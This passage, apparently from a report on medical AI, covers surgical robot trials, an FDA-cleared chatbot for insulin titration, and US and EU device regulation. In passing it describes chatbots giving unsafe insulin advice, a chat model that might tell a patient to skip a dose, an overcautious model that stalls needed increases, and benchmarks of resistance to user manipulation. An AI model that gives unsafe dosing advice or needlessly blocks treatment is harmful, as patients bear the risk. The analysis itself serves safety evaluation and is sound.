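Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a learned system, but it is weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed one operation in ten would still have a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. In people, major bile duct injuries occur in about 0.15% to 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals, according to Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. To show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was below even 0.36%, a robot would need about 830 operations without such an injury.

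The robot can correct itself by repositioning a clip applier before it closes, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. An organ on a bench also doesn't bleed or move with breathing the way one in a living animal does.

### A learned policy in live rabbits

By September 2026 another team had tested a learned system in living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a model on the recordings and let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits. It completed three of the four operations, cutting the tissue with electric current and taking 15 to 34 seconds each time.

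This was supervised action, because the surgeon positioned the instruments, pressed a key to tell the software which phase the operation had reached, and could take over at any time. The researchers had built a model to recognise the phase from video, but during the rabbit operations its output matched the surgeon's choice of phase only 24.6% of the time.

The current could flow only if five conditions held: the model's signal for it passed a threshold and came twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator interlock permitted it. These checks can prevent a stray burst of current, but they don't verify that the jaws are holding the right tissue. In the fourth rabbit, one robot arm began in an awkward position, so the controller stopped it before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of follow-up.

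Yee and colleagues had also set pass marks for the model before using it in the rabbits. On recordings it had not seen, its rate of wrongly calling for current had to be below 5%, and it was 1.9%. They had good reason not to rely on average error, because a model that copies surgeons more closely on old recordings can still be more dangerous when its own movements determine what happens next. In earlier simulations, some changes to the model made its movements match the recorded ones slightly better but raised the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port from 6% to 69%.

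*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in people. Some striking robot demonstrations involve no autonomy. Surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that removed a pig's gallbladder in San Diego, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

### Finding the bile duct

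The SRT-H experiment covered clipping and cutting, but not the dissection that exposes the tubes, which is often where the worst mistakes start in people. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and spare the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. Inflammation and scarring can make one look like the other. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which 97% resulted mainly from a visual illusion rather than poor technique.

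AI that labels the anatomy on the surgeon's video could help correct a surgeon's misperception of the anatomy, but a wrong label shown with high confidence could reinforce it. Cosma and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence from developers the closer an AI's output comes to an irreversible act.

| AI output | What a mistake could lead to | Use that Cosma and colleagues support now |
|---|---|---|
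| Finds the part of a recording that documents the anatomy | A reviewer looks at the wrong clip | Documentation and quality improvement, under hospital oversight |
| Labels ducts on live video | The surgeon looks at the wrong structure | Research or closely supervised feasibility studies |
| Marks areas as safe or dangerous to cut | The surgeon cuts in an area wrongly marked safe | Research only |
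| Declares a structure safe to divide | The surgeon cuts the bile duct | None |

In their pathway, a developer first defines the intended use and tests the model on operations kept entirely out of its training. Randomly splitting individual video frames isn't enough, because nearly identical frames from one operation can end up in both the training and test sets. The developer then freezes the model and tests it at other hospitals and on later cases. The model next goes through a silent trial, small live studies of usability and failures, and finally comparative trials and monitoring in routine use.

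Most research in the field is at an early stage. Of 39 studies, 24 had gone no further than offline or internal tests, eight had tested a model across hospitals or time periods, and six had tried one during live operations. The remaining study followed a system in routine use, but it measured how surgeons worked rather than patient outcomes. None of the 39 showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

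The pathway sets no numerical thresholds for passing, and its last stage would be expensive. A simple randomised trial would need about 15,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in major injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%. Cosma and colleagues suggest tracking intermediate measures in the meantime, but warn that improving these may not reduce injuries.

They also recommend that live alerts prompt the surgeon to look again, and never indicate that it is safe to cut. If the AI is uncertain or shows nothing, the surgeon should proceed as if it weren't there. False alerts take up time and, if there are many, the surgeon's attention, but a false all-clear can lead to a bile duct injury. By the same reasoning, software that draws a route past a hidden artery should need evidence from near the end of the pathway.

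### The FDA's guidance for surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what companies should submit before selling a "robotically assisted surgical device". Lee and colleagues explain that the agency prefers this term to "surgical robot" because it emphasises the surgeon's direct and continuous control. The draft's topics include delays, control of instrument motion, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for changes and for answers to questions about animal testing and simulation.

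*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency also scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on how to evaluate robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely.

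## Insulin advice by chatbot: a language model kept away from the dose

In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, and many people eventually need to inject it. They often start with one low daily dose of long-acting (basal) insulin and raise it every few days until their glucose before breakfast is on target, a process called titration. Each step is simple and less urgent than a surgeon's decision to cut, but progress is often slow because many patients see the clinician who adjusts their dose only every three to six months.

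UpDoc, co-founded by two Stanford doctors, makes an app that adjusts a patient's insulin dose between visits. The patient talks or types to the app and receives instructions for the next dose. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025, and on 25 June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced it as the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

The app is decision support because the patient still decides whether to inject, whereas an automated pump delivers insulin itself. But most patients can't judge a dose as well as a doctor can, and no clinician approves each change, so the calculation has to be nearly as reliable as one that runs a pump.

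### From a patient's report to a dose

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application. In the portal, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if glucose is too high or too low. The cloud application contains a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". The FDA doesn't specify which one calculates the dose, but the names suggest that the Clinical Service does. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) likewise concludes that the conversation software probably turns speech into structured data and passes it to a fixed protocol.

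UpDoc wrote a more detailed summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. No single change can exceed 20% of the dose unless the clinician sets another limit. The dose can go up every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can go down daily. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

A hypothetical patient injects 20 units of insulin each evening. Her doctor's target for her blood sugar before breakfast is 80 to 130 mg/dL. If her average over three mornings is above 130, the plan adds 2 units. If any reading is below 70, it subtracts 2. The maximum dose is 40 units.

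One morning she tells the app that her glucose is 162, that she took her 20 units and that she feels fine. The conversation service records those three facts. Her previous two readings were 170 and 158, so the average of the three is 163 and the rule returns 22 units. The table shows how other reports could change the answer.

| What she reports | What the app tells her |
|---|---|
| Glucose 162, no symptoms | Take 22 units tonight |
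| Glucose 62, no symptoms | Eat something sweet, and take 18 units tonight |
| Glucose 162, and shaking during the night, which her plan covers | Whatever the plan specifies, such as a lower dose |
| Glucose 162, and sudden blurred vision, which her plan doesn't cover | Seek medical attention; the system locks |

Any symptom outside the plan, including the blurred vision, locks the system without a diagnosis from the app, so its designers didn't have to foresee every illness that might make a higher dose dangerous. The public documents don't cover whether she should inject her usual 20 units that night or who releases the lock. Her doctor would need to settle both in advance.

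The 20% limit applies to each change, so it doesn't limit the total. If the plan had no maximum, five 20% increases, three days apart, would take her from 20 units to about 50 in 15 days. The d-Nav System, the older dose calculator that UpDoc compared its app with, raises doses no more than once a week, so it would allow two increases in that time, to about 29 units. UpDoc's faster schedule makes the clinician's maximum dose more important.

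### What the FDA reviewed

UpDoc had to show that its app was substantially equivalent to d-Nav. The FDA's decision summary marks "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". The agency relied on documents about the software's design, testing and cybersecurity, and on human-factors studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. It concluded that they could do so safely, but the summary doesn't give the number of participants or the error rates.

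That is reasonable evidence for the arithmetic, because testers can run the rule on thousands of combinations of readings and compare each answer with the plan. It is weaker evidence for the conversation, and the FDA published no figures for how often the software records a wrong number or misses a symptom.

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. That part of the description comes from UpDoc. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics wasn't sure it referred to the December clearance, though the law firm Steptoe later treated the announced and cleared products as the same. Innolitics cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4, but the FDA's public record names no model, version or testing method. The public therefore can't tell how closely, if at all, the agency examined the language model.

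UpDoc's announcement also describes software that arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care for chronic disease. The clearance covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes.

The FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the app. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists five, and UpDoc's own summary also has five. Among other things, the plan lets UpDoc change the default glucose target, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can configure and the definitions of symptoms. UpDoc may also add insulins, carbohydrate counting, languages and new ways of entering data.

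Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions as they are. The software must pass all its tests, and glucose values imported from another source must match hand-entered ones exactly. An outsider with the test records could check whether the software met those criteria.

The plan is less convincing when it treats adding Spanish or Mandarin as an interface improvement. The dose calculation would stay the same, but the conversation service would have to recognise symptoms in words it hadn't handled before, so each new language needs its own safety test. The plan doesn't list replacing the language model, so UpDoc would have to assess whether that change needed a new application.

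### The smart speaker trial

The main clinical evidence for this approach comes from an earlier system. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues randomly assigned 39 adults at four Stanford clinics to titration by smart speaker or to usual care, and analysed the 32 who completed enrolment. Nayak and Vakili later co-founded UpDoc.

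For eight weeks, patients in the first group spent about two minutes a day telling an Amazon speaker their glucose and insulin dose. It replied with a dose from a protocol their clinician had chosen. Patients in the other group had a speaker that reminded them to fill in an online log, and their clinicians adjusted the insulin as usual.

| Result | Voice system (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
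|---|---|---|
| Reached their glucose goal | 13 | 4 |
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Average adherence to insulin, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of non-severe low glucose | 11 | 10 |

The benefit is large, though the trial probably exaggerates it. Glucose worsened in the usual-care group, which widened the gap between the groups, and some of those patients kept incomplete logs, so they may have taken more insulin than they recorded. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but 16 people followed for eight weeks add up to only about two and a half patient-years, so the true rate could be as high as 1.2 events per person per year.

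The most likely reason for the improvement is that the voice system changed doses more than four times as often. Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive, gives much the same explanation in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*. The trial didn't compare the voice system with an ordinary app that used the same rules, so it can't show that talking helped.

The trial also tells us little about how a language model would perform, because the speaker followed a rules-based script and handled only once-daily basal insulin. UpDoc's app also covers mealtime and premixed insulins, some of which act within minutes and leave less time to correct an error. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the trial system "wasn't UpDoc at that time". Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) nevertheless attributes the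 trial's results to "the technology" that the FDA cleared.

### What can still go wrong in the conversation

A deterministic rule gives the right answer only if its inputs are correct. Suppose a patient's last two readings were 140 and 135, and this morning's is 68. She says "sixty-eight" but the software records 168. Her plan should cut the dose to 18 units, but the app calculates an average of 148 and tells her to take 22. The more urgent mistake is that it doesn't tell her to eat something sweet.

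A check for impossible values won't catch this error, because 168 is an ordinary reading. The limit on each change keeps the overdose small, and if the software records the next low reading correctly, it can cut the dose the following day. The danger is greater if the software keeps getting the same person's numbers wrong, perhaps because of an accent. A Bluetooth glucose meter or a continuous sensor avoids the problem, and UpDoc's app accepts both. The app could also repeat each spoken number and ask the patient to confirm it. The FDA's documents don't describe such a step, though they show that patients can see their recorded readings.

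If the software gets all 300 spoken readings right in a test, it probably mishears fewer than 1% of readings. But at a 1% error rate, someone who reports once a day would have three or four wrong entries a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 readings without an error, from speakers who resemble the patients.

A missed symptom is harder to catch. If a patient mentions that she felt "a bit wobbly, probably the heat", and the conversation service doesn't recognise this as a possible symptom, the rule never receives the report and can't lock. A low glucose reading might reveal the cause of the wobbliness, but chest pain may leave no trace in the readings. The app could ask about specific symptoms every day, requiring a yes or no to each, and clinicians could read a sample of conversations to find out what the service misses. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation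 that doctors still double-check the system. If the system locked at every passing complaint, patients might stop mentioning them.

The software can also give wrong advice about a correct dose. For example, the rule returns 22 units, the patient asks whether she can skip the dose because she feels well, and the model answers that she can. Limits on the dose calculation can't prevent that. Showing the dose instruction on screen in fixed wording, separate from the chat, would let her notice if the chat contradicted it.

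The app could also check the model's replies before the patient sees them. *SSMCGM-Stream* (Isaac and Patel, 2026) describes a research assistant for type 1 diabetes that does this. A forecasting model produces the numbers, a language model puts them into words, and a deterministic filter rejects numbers and treatment claims that the forecast doesn't support. Isaac and Patel tested the filter by altering a forecast to see whether the reply changed with it, and by trying to provoke unsafe advice. Such a filter is good at catching wrong numbers but less suited to catching a misleading explanation of a correct number.

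### The case for keeping the model away from the dose

General-purpose chatbots still make basic mistakes about insulin. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed as parents of children with type 1 diabetes and asked chatbots what to do about a high glucose reading. They counted replies that recommended insulin immediately without an adequate warning about insulin still active from earlier doses (insulin on board). The rate ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface.

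Such replies became very rare when the question mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose. The models could evidently use this information but often didn't ask for it, whereas a fixed protocol includes the required questions every time. The test questions were invented and concerned type 1 diabetes, so the percentages don't apply to UpDoc's patients, but the results show why a company would want the required questions in code.

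A deterministic rule is also easier to investigate after an injury, as in a defibrillator. Atman Health (2026) chose a similar design for heart failure drugs, where a wrong adjustment can damage the kidneys or disturb the heart's rhythm. Its language model reads records and talks to patients, while an engine with more than 9,000 written criteria makes the decisions. Atman sells this design, but its argument about inspection also applies to insulin.

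The objection is that UpDoc's rule does not use most of what a patient might say. If she mentions that she has started taking steroids, which raise glucose, or that she has stopped eating dinner, a doctor would reconsider the plan. The rule has no input for either fact unless the conversation service passes it on as a symptom or a missed meal. A capable model might detect the change weeks before her next appointment.

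There is some evidence that AI can set insulin doses well. Consultant360's *AI-Based Insulin Decision System Matches Physician-Guided Therapy for Type 2 Diabetes* describes a randomised trial by Ying and colleagues in which AI-assisted dosing controlled glucose about as well as senior endocrinologists did. But according to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025), the trial's 149 patients were in hospital, where staff can respond quickly to a bad dose.

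Adapting to the individual doesn't always help. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of a calculator for type 1 diabetes that learned from each user's past doses. Among the 33 people analysed, it did no better than a fixed calculator, and they accepted 79% of its meal doses, compared with 94% of the fixed calculator's.

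Another design lets the language model choose the dose and uses fixed rules to block dangerous doses. In simulations reported in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026), the best model kept adults' glucose in range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a standard dosing method. But the rate of extreme glucose, below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, was 1.6% with the model and 0.35% with the standard method. The model was at a disadvantage because it received no meal announcements, but the fixed rules still didn't make it as safe as the simpler standard method.

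UpDoc's next project is somewhat closer to that design. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* reports that the company has a US government contract to build an agent for heart patients, and that rules written by clinicians will check every action the agent proposes.

A smaller step would be to keep UpDoc's dosing rule and let the model postpone an increase or call the clinician, but never raise a dose. The model could then call the clinician about the steroids and the missed dinners. The first software to control insulin pumps could likewise only withhold insulin. An overcautious model would bring back the delays the app is meant to end, so the clinician would need to limit how many increases the model could postpone in a row.

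## How US and European law separate advice from control

Software that tells a patient how much insulin to inject, as UpDoc's app does, is a medical device under US law. Some software that advises doctors is not, so its maker can sell it without FDA review. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. European law has no equivalent exemption and classifies software mainly by how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient.

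### The four US criteria

The January 2026 guidance FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
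3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion depends partly on how often the software gets a reading. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose sensor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

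Under the third criterion, the software may offer a list of options, even a ranked list, but may not issue a specific directive. The January guidance relaxed this where only one option is clinically appropriate, saying that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option if it meets the other criteria. This policy is weaker than an exemption, because the agency can change it without Congress.

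Under the fourth criterion, the FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. Several of its examples show how a small change can bring software under its oversight as a device.

| Software the FDA would leave alone | Version it oversees as a device | What changed |
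|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease or stroke | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Time |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Time |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements | Time and type of data |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |

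To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. But the criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable, and the FDA expects usability tests only in some cases. A company could therefore meet it with good explanations that busy doctors don't read, a concern raised by the Imperial eye-tracking study.

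### A reminder, an alarm and a dose

Software might remind a doctor that a patient with diabetes is due for a glycated haemoglobin test. The FDA gives almost exactly this example of software that is not a device. The software matches a diagnosis and a date to a published guideline, and the doctor can quickly check both.

Some alarms analyse the continuous signal from a line in an artery and warn that blood pressure is about to fall. Such an alarm only observes, but it fails the first criterion because it analyses a signal, so it is a device. It would probably fail the fourth as well, since a nurse has to respond within minutes. US law can therefore regulate software that only monitors patients while exempting software that recommends treatment. One reason to regulate monitoring software is that people act on readings they can't check, as the faulty Libre 3 sensors showed.

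The third tool, like the AI Clinician, recommends a vasopressor dose in sepsis. If it uses blood pressure from a bedside monitor, summarised every four hours, the FDA would probably treat those repeated measurements as a pattern. A developer might avoid this by using only the occasional values that nurses write down. But the tool would still recommend a single dose, and doctors disagree about the right dose in sepsis, so the allowance for cases with only one appropriate option wouldn't cover it.

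Offering several doses would help with the third criterion, but in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a choice of options didn't reliably improve doctors' decisions. The fourth criterion would still be a problem, since a patient in septic shock can't wait long for a vasopressor.

The FDA does exempt software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. This is also advice about fluids for a sick patient, but it comes once a day and leaves time to think. The FDA has not checked whether the suggestions are good, so the exemption isn't a sign of quality.

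### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The exemption determines only whether the FDA can regulate a product. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper about how it might assess devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or other content). The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not policy, draft guidance or final guidance, and that it does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out its ideas.

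The FDA suggests placing each software function on a grid. One axis is activity, which has four levels, in which the software gives information that doesn't direct action, gives information that does, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. These levels are close to the four roles from observation to autonomous control. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

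Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising on basal insulin adjustments is high, although both only provide information. Among actions taken without human approval, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

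The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make it less directive. The FDA also asks about measurement software whose users can't tell whether an output is correct, a problem surgeons have with navigation screens.

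Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each region requires, or how the regions correspond to the existing classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It also raises the concern that companies will design products to fall just inside an easier category.

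Both complaints are reasonable. The Chamber also wants a product's placement to take into account whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects the patient. That makes sense only if someone has measured how many errors the reviewer catches, as in the mammogram and sepsis experiments.

### Testing competence, then confirming it in the clinic

Because nobody can test every question a person might ask a chatbot, the FDA is considering assessing chatbots somewhat like doctors, with an examination of core skills followed by observation in practice. The company would test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

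Innolitics describes ten elements of the first stage, benchmarking. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task when a user tries to manipulate the software, and admitting uncertainty. Others cover dose calculations, unit conversions, and performance across accents and dialects, which would matter for an app that takes spoken glucose readings. Companies would fix the scoring and pass marks in advance, and the expert graders would have to be independent of the company and the model's developer. A language model could serve as a grader if it met the same standard of independence.

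Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that this is mostly ordinary device testing under new names. More seriously, Lenz says that pass marks should come from a device's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for software whose outputs vary. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" and prefers to test named tasks under defined conditions. The Chamber's approach seems better for anything that affects a dose, because a model can reproduce every guideline correctly and still record 68 as 168.

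The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. The last column of the table applies them to software that would set treatment itself.

| Form of confirmation | What happens | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software processes inputs from past patients | What would have happened if they had received its doses |
| Shadow deployment (a silent trial) | It runs on live data, and staff never see the output | The effect of many of its decisions in a row |
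| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult it | How a sick body responds to treatment |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Whether the treatment they prefer helps patients |
| Prospective study | It is used in care under a study plan, sometimes in a randomised trial | Harms too rare for the study to detect |

The FDA suggests that many products may not need a prospective study. A new closed loop built on a learned model seems to need one, because the software's own actions affect the readings it gets next only in such a study.

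The FDA also asks about agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps using other software. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports particular concern about agents whose actions control another medical device. Suppose a hospital allows an agent to read charts, write notes and send settings to an infusion pump. The pump's maker tested the pump with nurses entering the rates, and the agent's developer may have tested the agent only on paperwork. In that case, neither has tested the closed loop that forms when the agent reads a patient's blood pressure and changes the pump's rate in response.

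The paper proposes no separate rules for such agents, but its benchmarking element for them covers whether they recognise when a tool has failed and stop for a person before an irreversible step. Hospitals would also need to know which connections can change treatment, because an agent with access to a pump can go from giving advice to controlling treatment without any change to the model.

### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after it

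The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, makes the best case for this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, often months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The strongest argument against it is that monitoring finds some of those failures only after they have hurt people.

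A hypothetical fault that seriously injures one patient in 1,000 each month supports both arguments. A one-month trial with 300 patients would have a 74% chance of recording no such injury. If 20,000 people then used the product, about 20 would be injured in the first month. Monitoring could reveal the fault and limit further harm, but only if someone recognised the injuries, connected them to the software and could switch it off.

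A company whose app raises insulin every few days might see trouble in the glucose readings before anyone is badly hurt, but with a device that can kill within minutes, the first sign of trouble may be a death. Promised follow-up can also fail to happen, as with the two SEDASYS studies that ended before settling anything. The trade is reasonable where errors show up early and can be reversed, which is mostly at the low-consequence end of the grid.

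Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade in practice. Its earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to answer some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. Lenz adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

The FDA is already trying something similar with TEMPO, a voluntary pilot it announced on 5 December 2025. Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* explains that companies in the pilot can supply digital health devices without premarket authorisation for care covered by ACCESS, a federal payment experiment, and that the FDA reviews real-world data from their use.

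In September 2026 the news outlet STAT reported that the pilot was open to generative AI. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) lists Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind as participants and reports critics' complaint that the companies largely define their own safety boundaries. Limbic and SonderMind work in mental health, Cadence monitors chronic disease remotely, and Dexcom makes glucose sensors, so the pilot will probably show little about how the trade would work for a ventilator.

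### The responses since October

The comment period for the discussion paper closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, called for oversight based on risk.

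An earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices had divided commenters in a similar way. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements.

The FDA had not turned the comments into policy by early December. Rick Abramson, who runs its digital health centre, has said the agency aims to issue formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

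### Why a new role is more than an update

Predetermined change control plans let a company make listed changes to a device without a new application. The FDA accepted the first ones as early as 2020, which Covington reports was several years before Congress expressly authorised them. For AI software, the FDA expects a plan to describe each change, explain how the company will test and release it, and assess the benefits and risks. The device has to stay within its intended use.

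Moving from decision support to control changes the intended use, even if the company doesn't change the model. For example, "recommends a vasopressor rate to a doctor" becomes "sets the vasopressor rate".

The old tests also stop being adequate. Suppose a plan allows updates to a dose recommender if no more than 1% of its recommendations are unsafe. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 10 could be unsafe, and if doctors stop 83% of those, as they did in the Imperial simulation, about two reach patients. If the same software is connected to a pump, all 10 do. Roughly six times as many unsafe doses reach patients, even though the software's test score hasn't changed. The test also doesn't cover what happens when a sensor slips, a connection drops or one dose overlaps with the next, all of which the FDA expects manufacturers to examine under its closed-loop guidance.

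Even ordinary updates to generative AI are hard to plan. Hall Render notes that changes to prompts, safeguards or the underlying model may be difficult to specify in advance, and that the model's supplier may change it without the device company's request. The FDA suggests using the original benchmark results as a baseline and repeating the tests after each change. It also raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's supplier could describe the model, its known failures and its update commitments. The device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

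Congress may loosen the process. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Faster review would help with updates, but a company that wanted to widen its software's role would still need evidence about the new role.

### European device classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. A manufacturer can certify most class I software itself, but needs a notified body to certify software in class IIa or above.

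Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The class is IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.

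Under EU law, whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation doesn't affect whether the software is a medical device. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the previous device law, that a program that uses patient data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the body. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions it exempts.

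Rule 22, which deals with control, puts a treatment device in class III, Europe's highest class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples include closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. An automated insulin system is therefore in class III in Europe, while in the United States its controller software can be in class II if it meets the special controls.

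| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline reminder | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria | Usually class IIa if it uses a patient's data to inform treatment |
| Alarm from a continuous blood pressure signal | Device | Class IIb |
| Vasopressor dose recommender | Device | Class III or IIb |
| Closed loop that sets the vasopressor dose | Device | Class III |

The dose recommender's class is uncertain. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, which points to class III, but guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group can place software that guides treatment in a critical situation in class IIb. If a notified body chose class III, the recommender and the closed loop would be in the same class, but the manufacturer would still need different evidence to show that each is safe for its own purpose.

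### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties on top of the device rules. If a notified body must assess a medical device, which for most software means class IIa or above, the Act treats the device as high-risk AI when it is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Software that only follows rules written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a fixed insulin protocol might not count as AI, while a learned controller would.

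The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

| Applies from | Duty | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | Everyone |
| 2 August 2025 | Document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them | The model's supplier |
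| 2 August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Makers of chatbots, including medical ones |
| 2 August 2028 | Manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and logs, provide instructions, allow human oversight, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity | Makers of high-risk AI devices |

Until the high-risk duties begin, the device rules still apply to these AI products. Once they begin, a manufacturer can cover them in the same documents and notified-body assessment as its device duties. Hospitals that use the AI will have their own duties. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. If lawmakers adopt that change, the 2028 date will matter much less.

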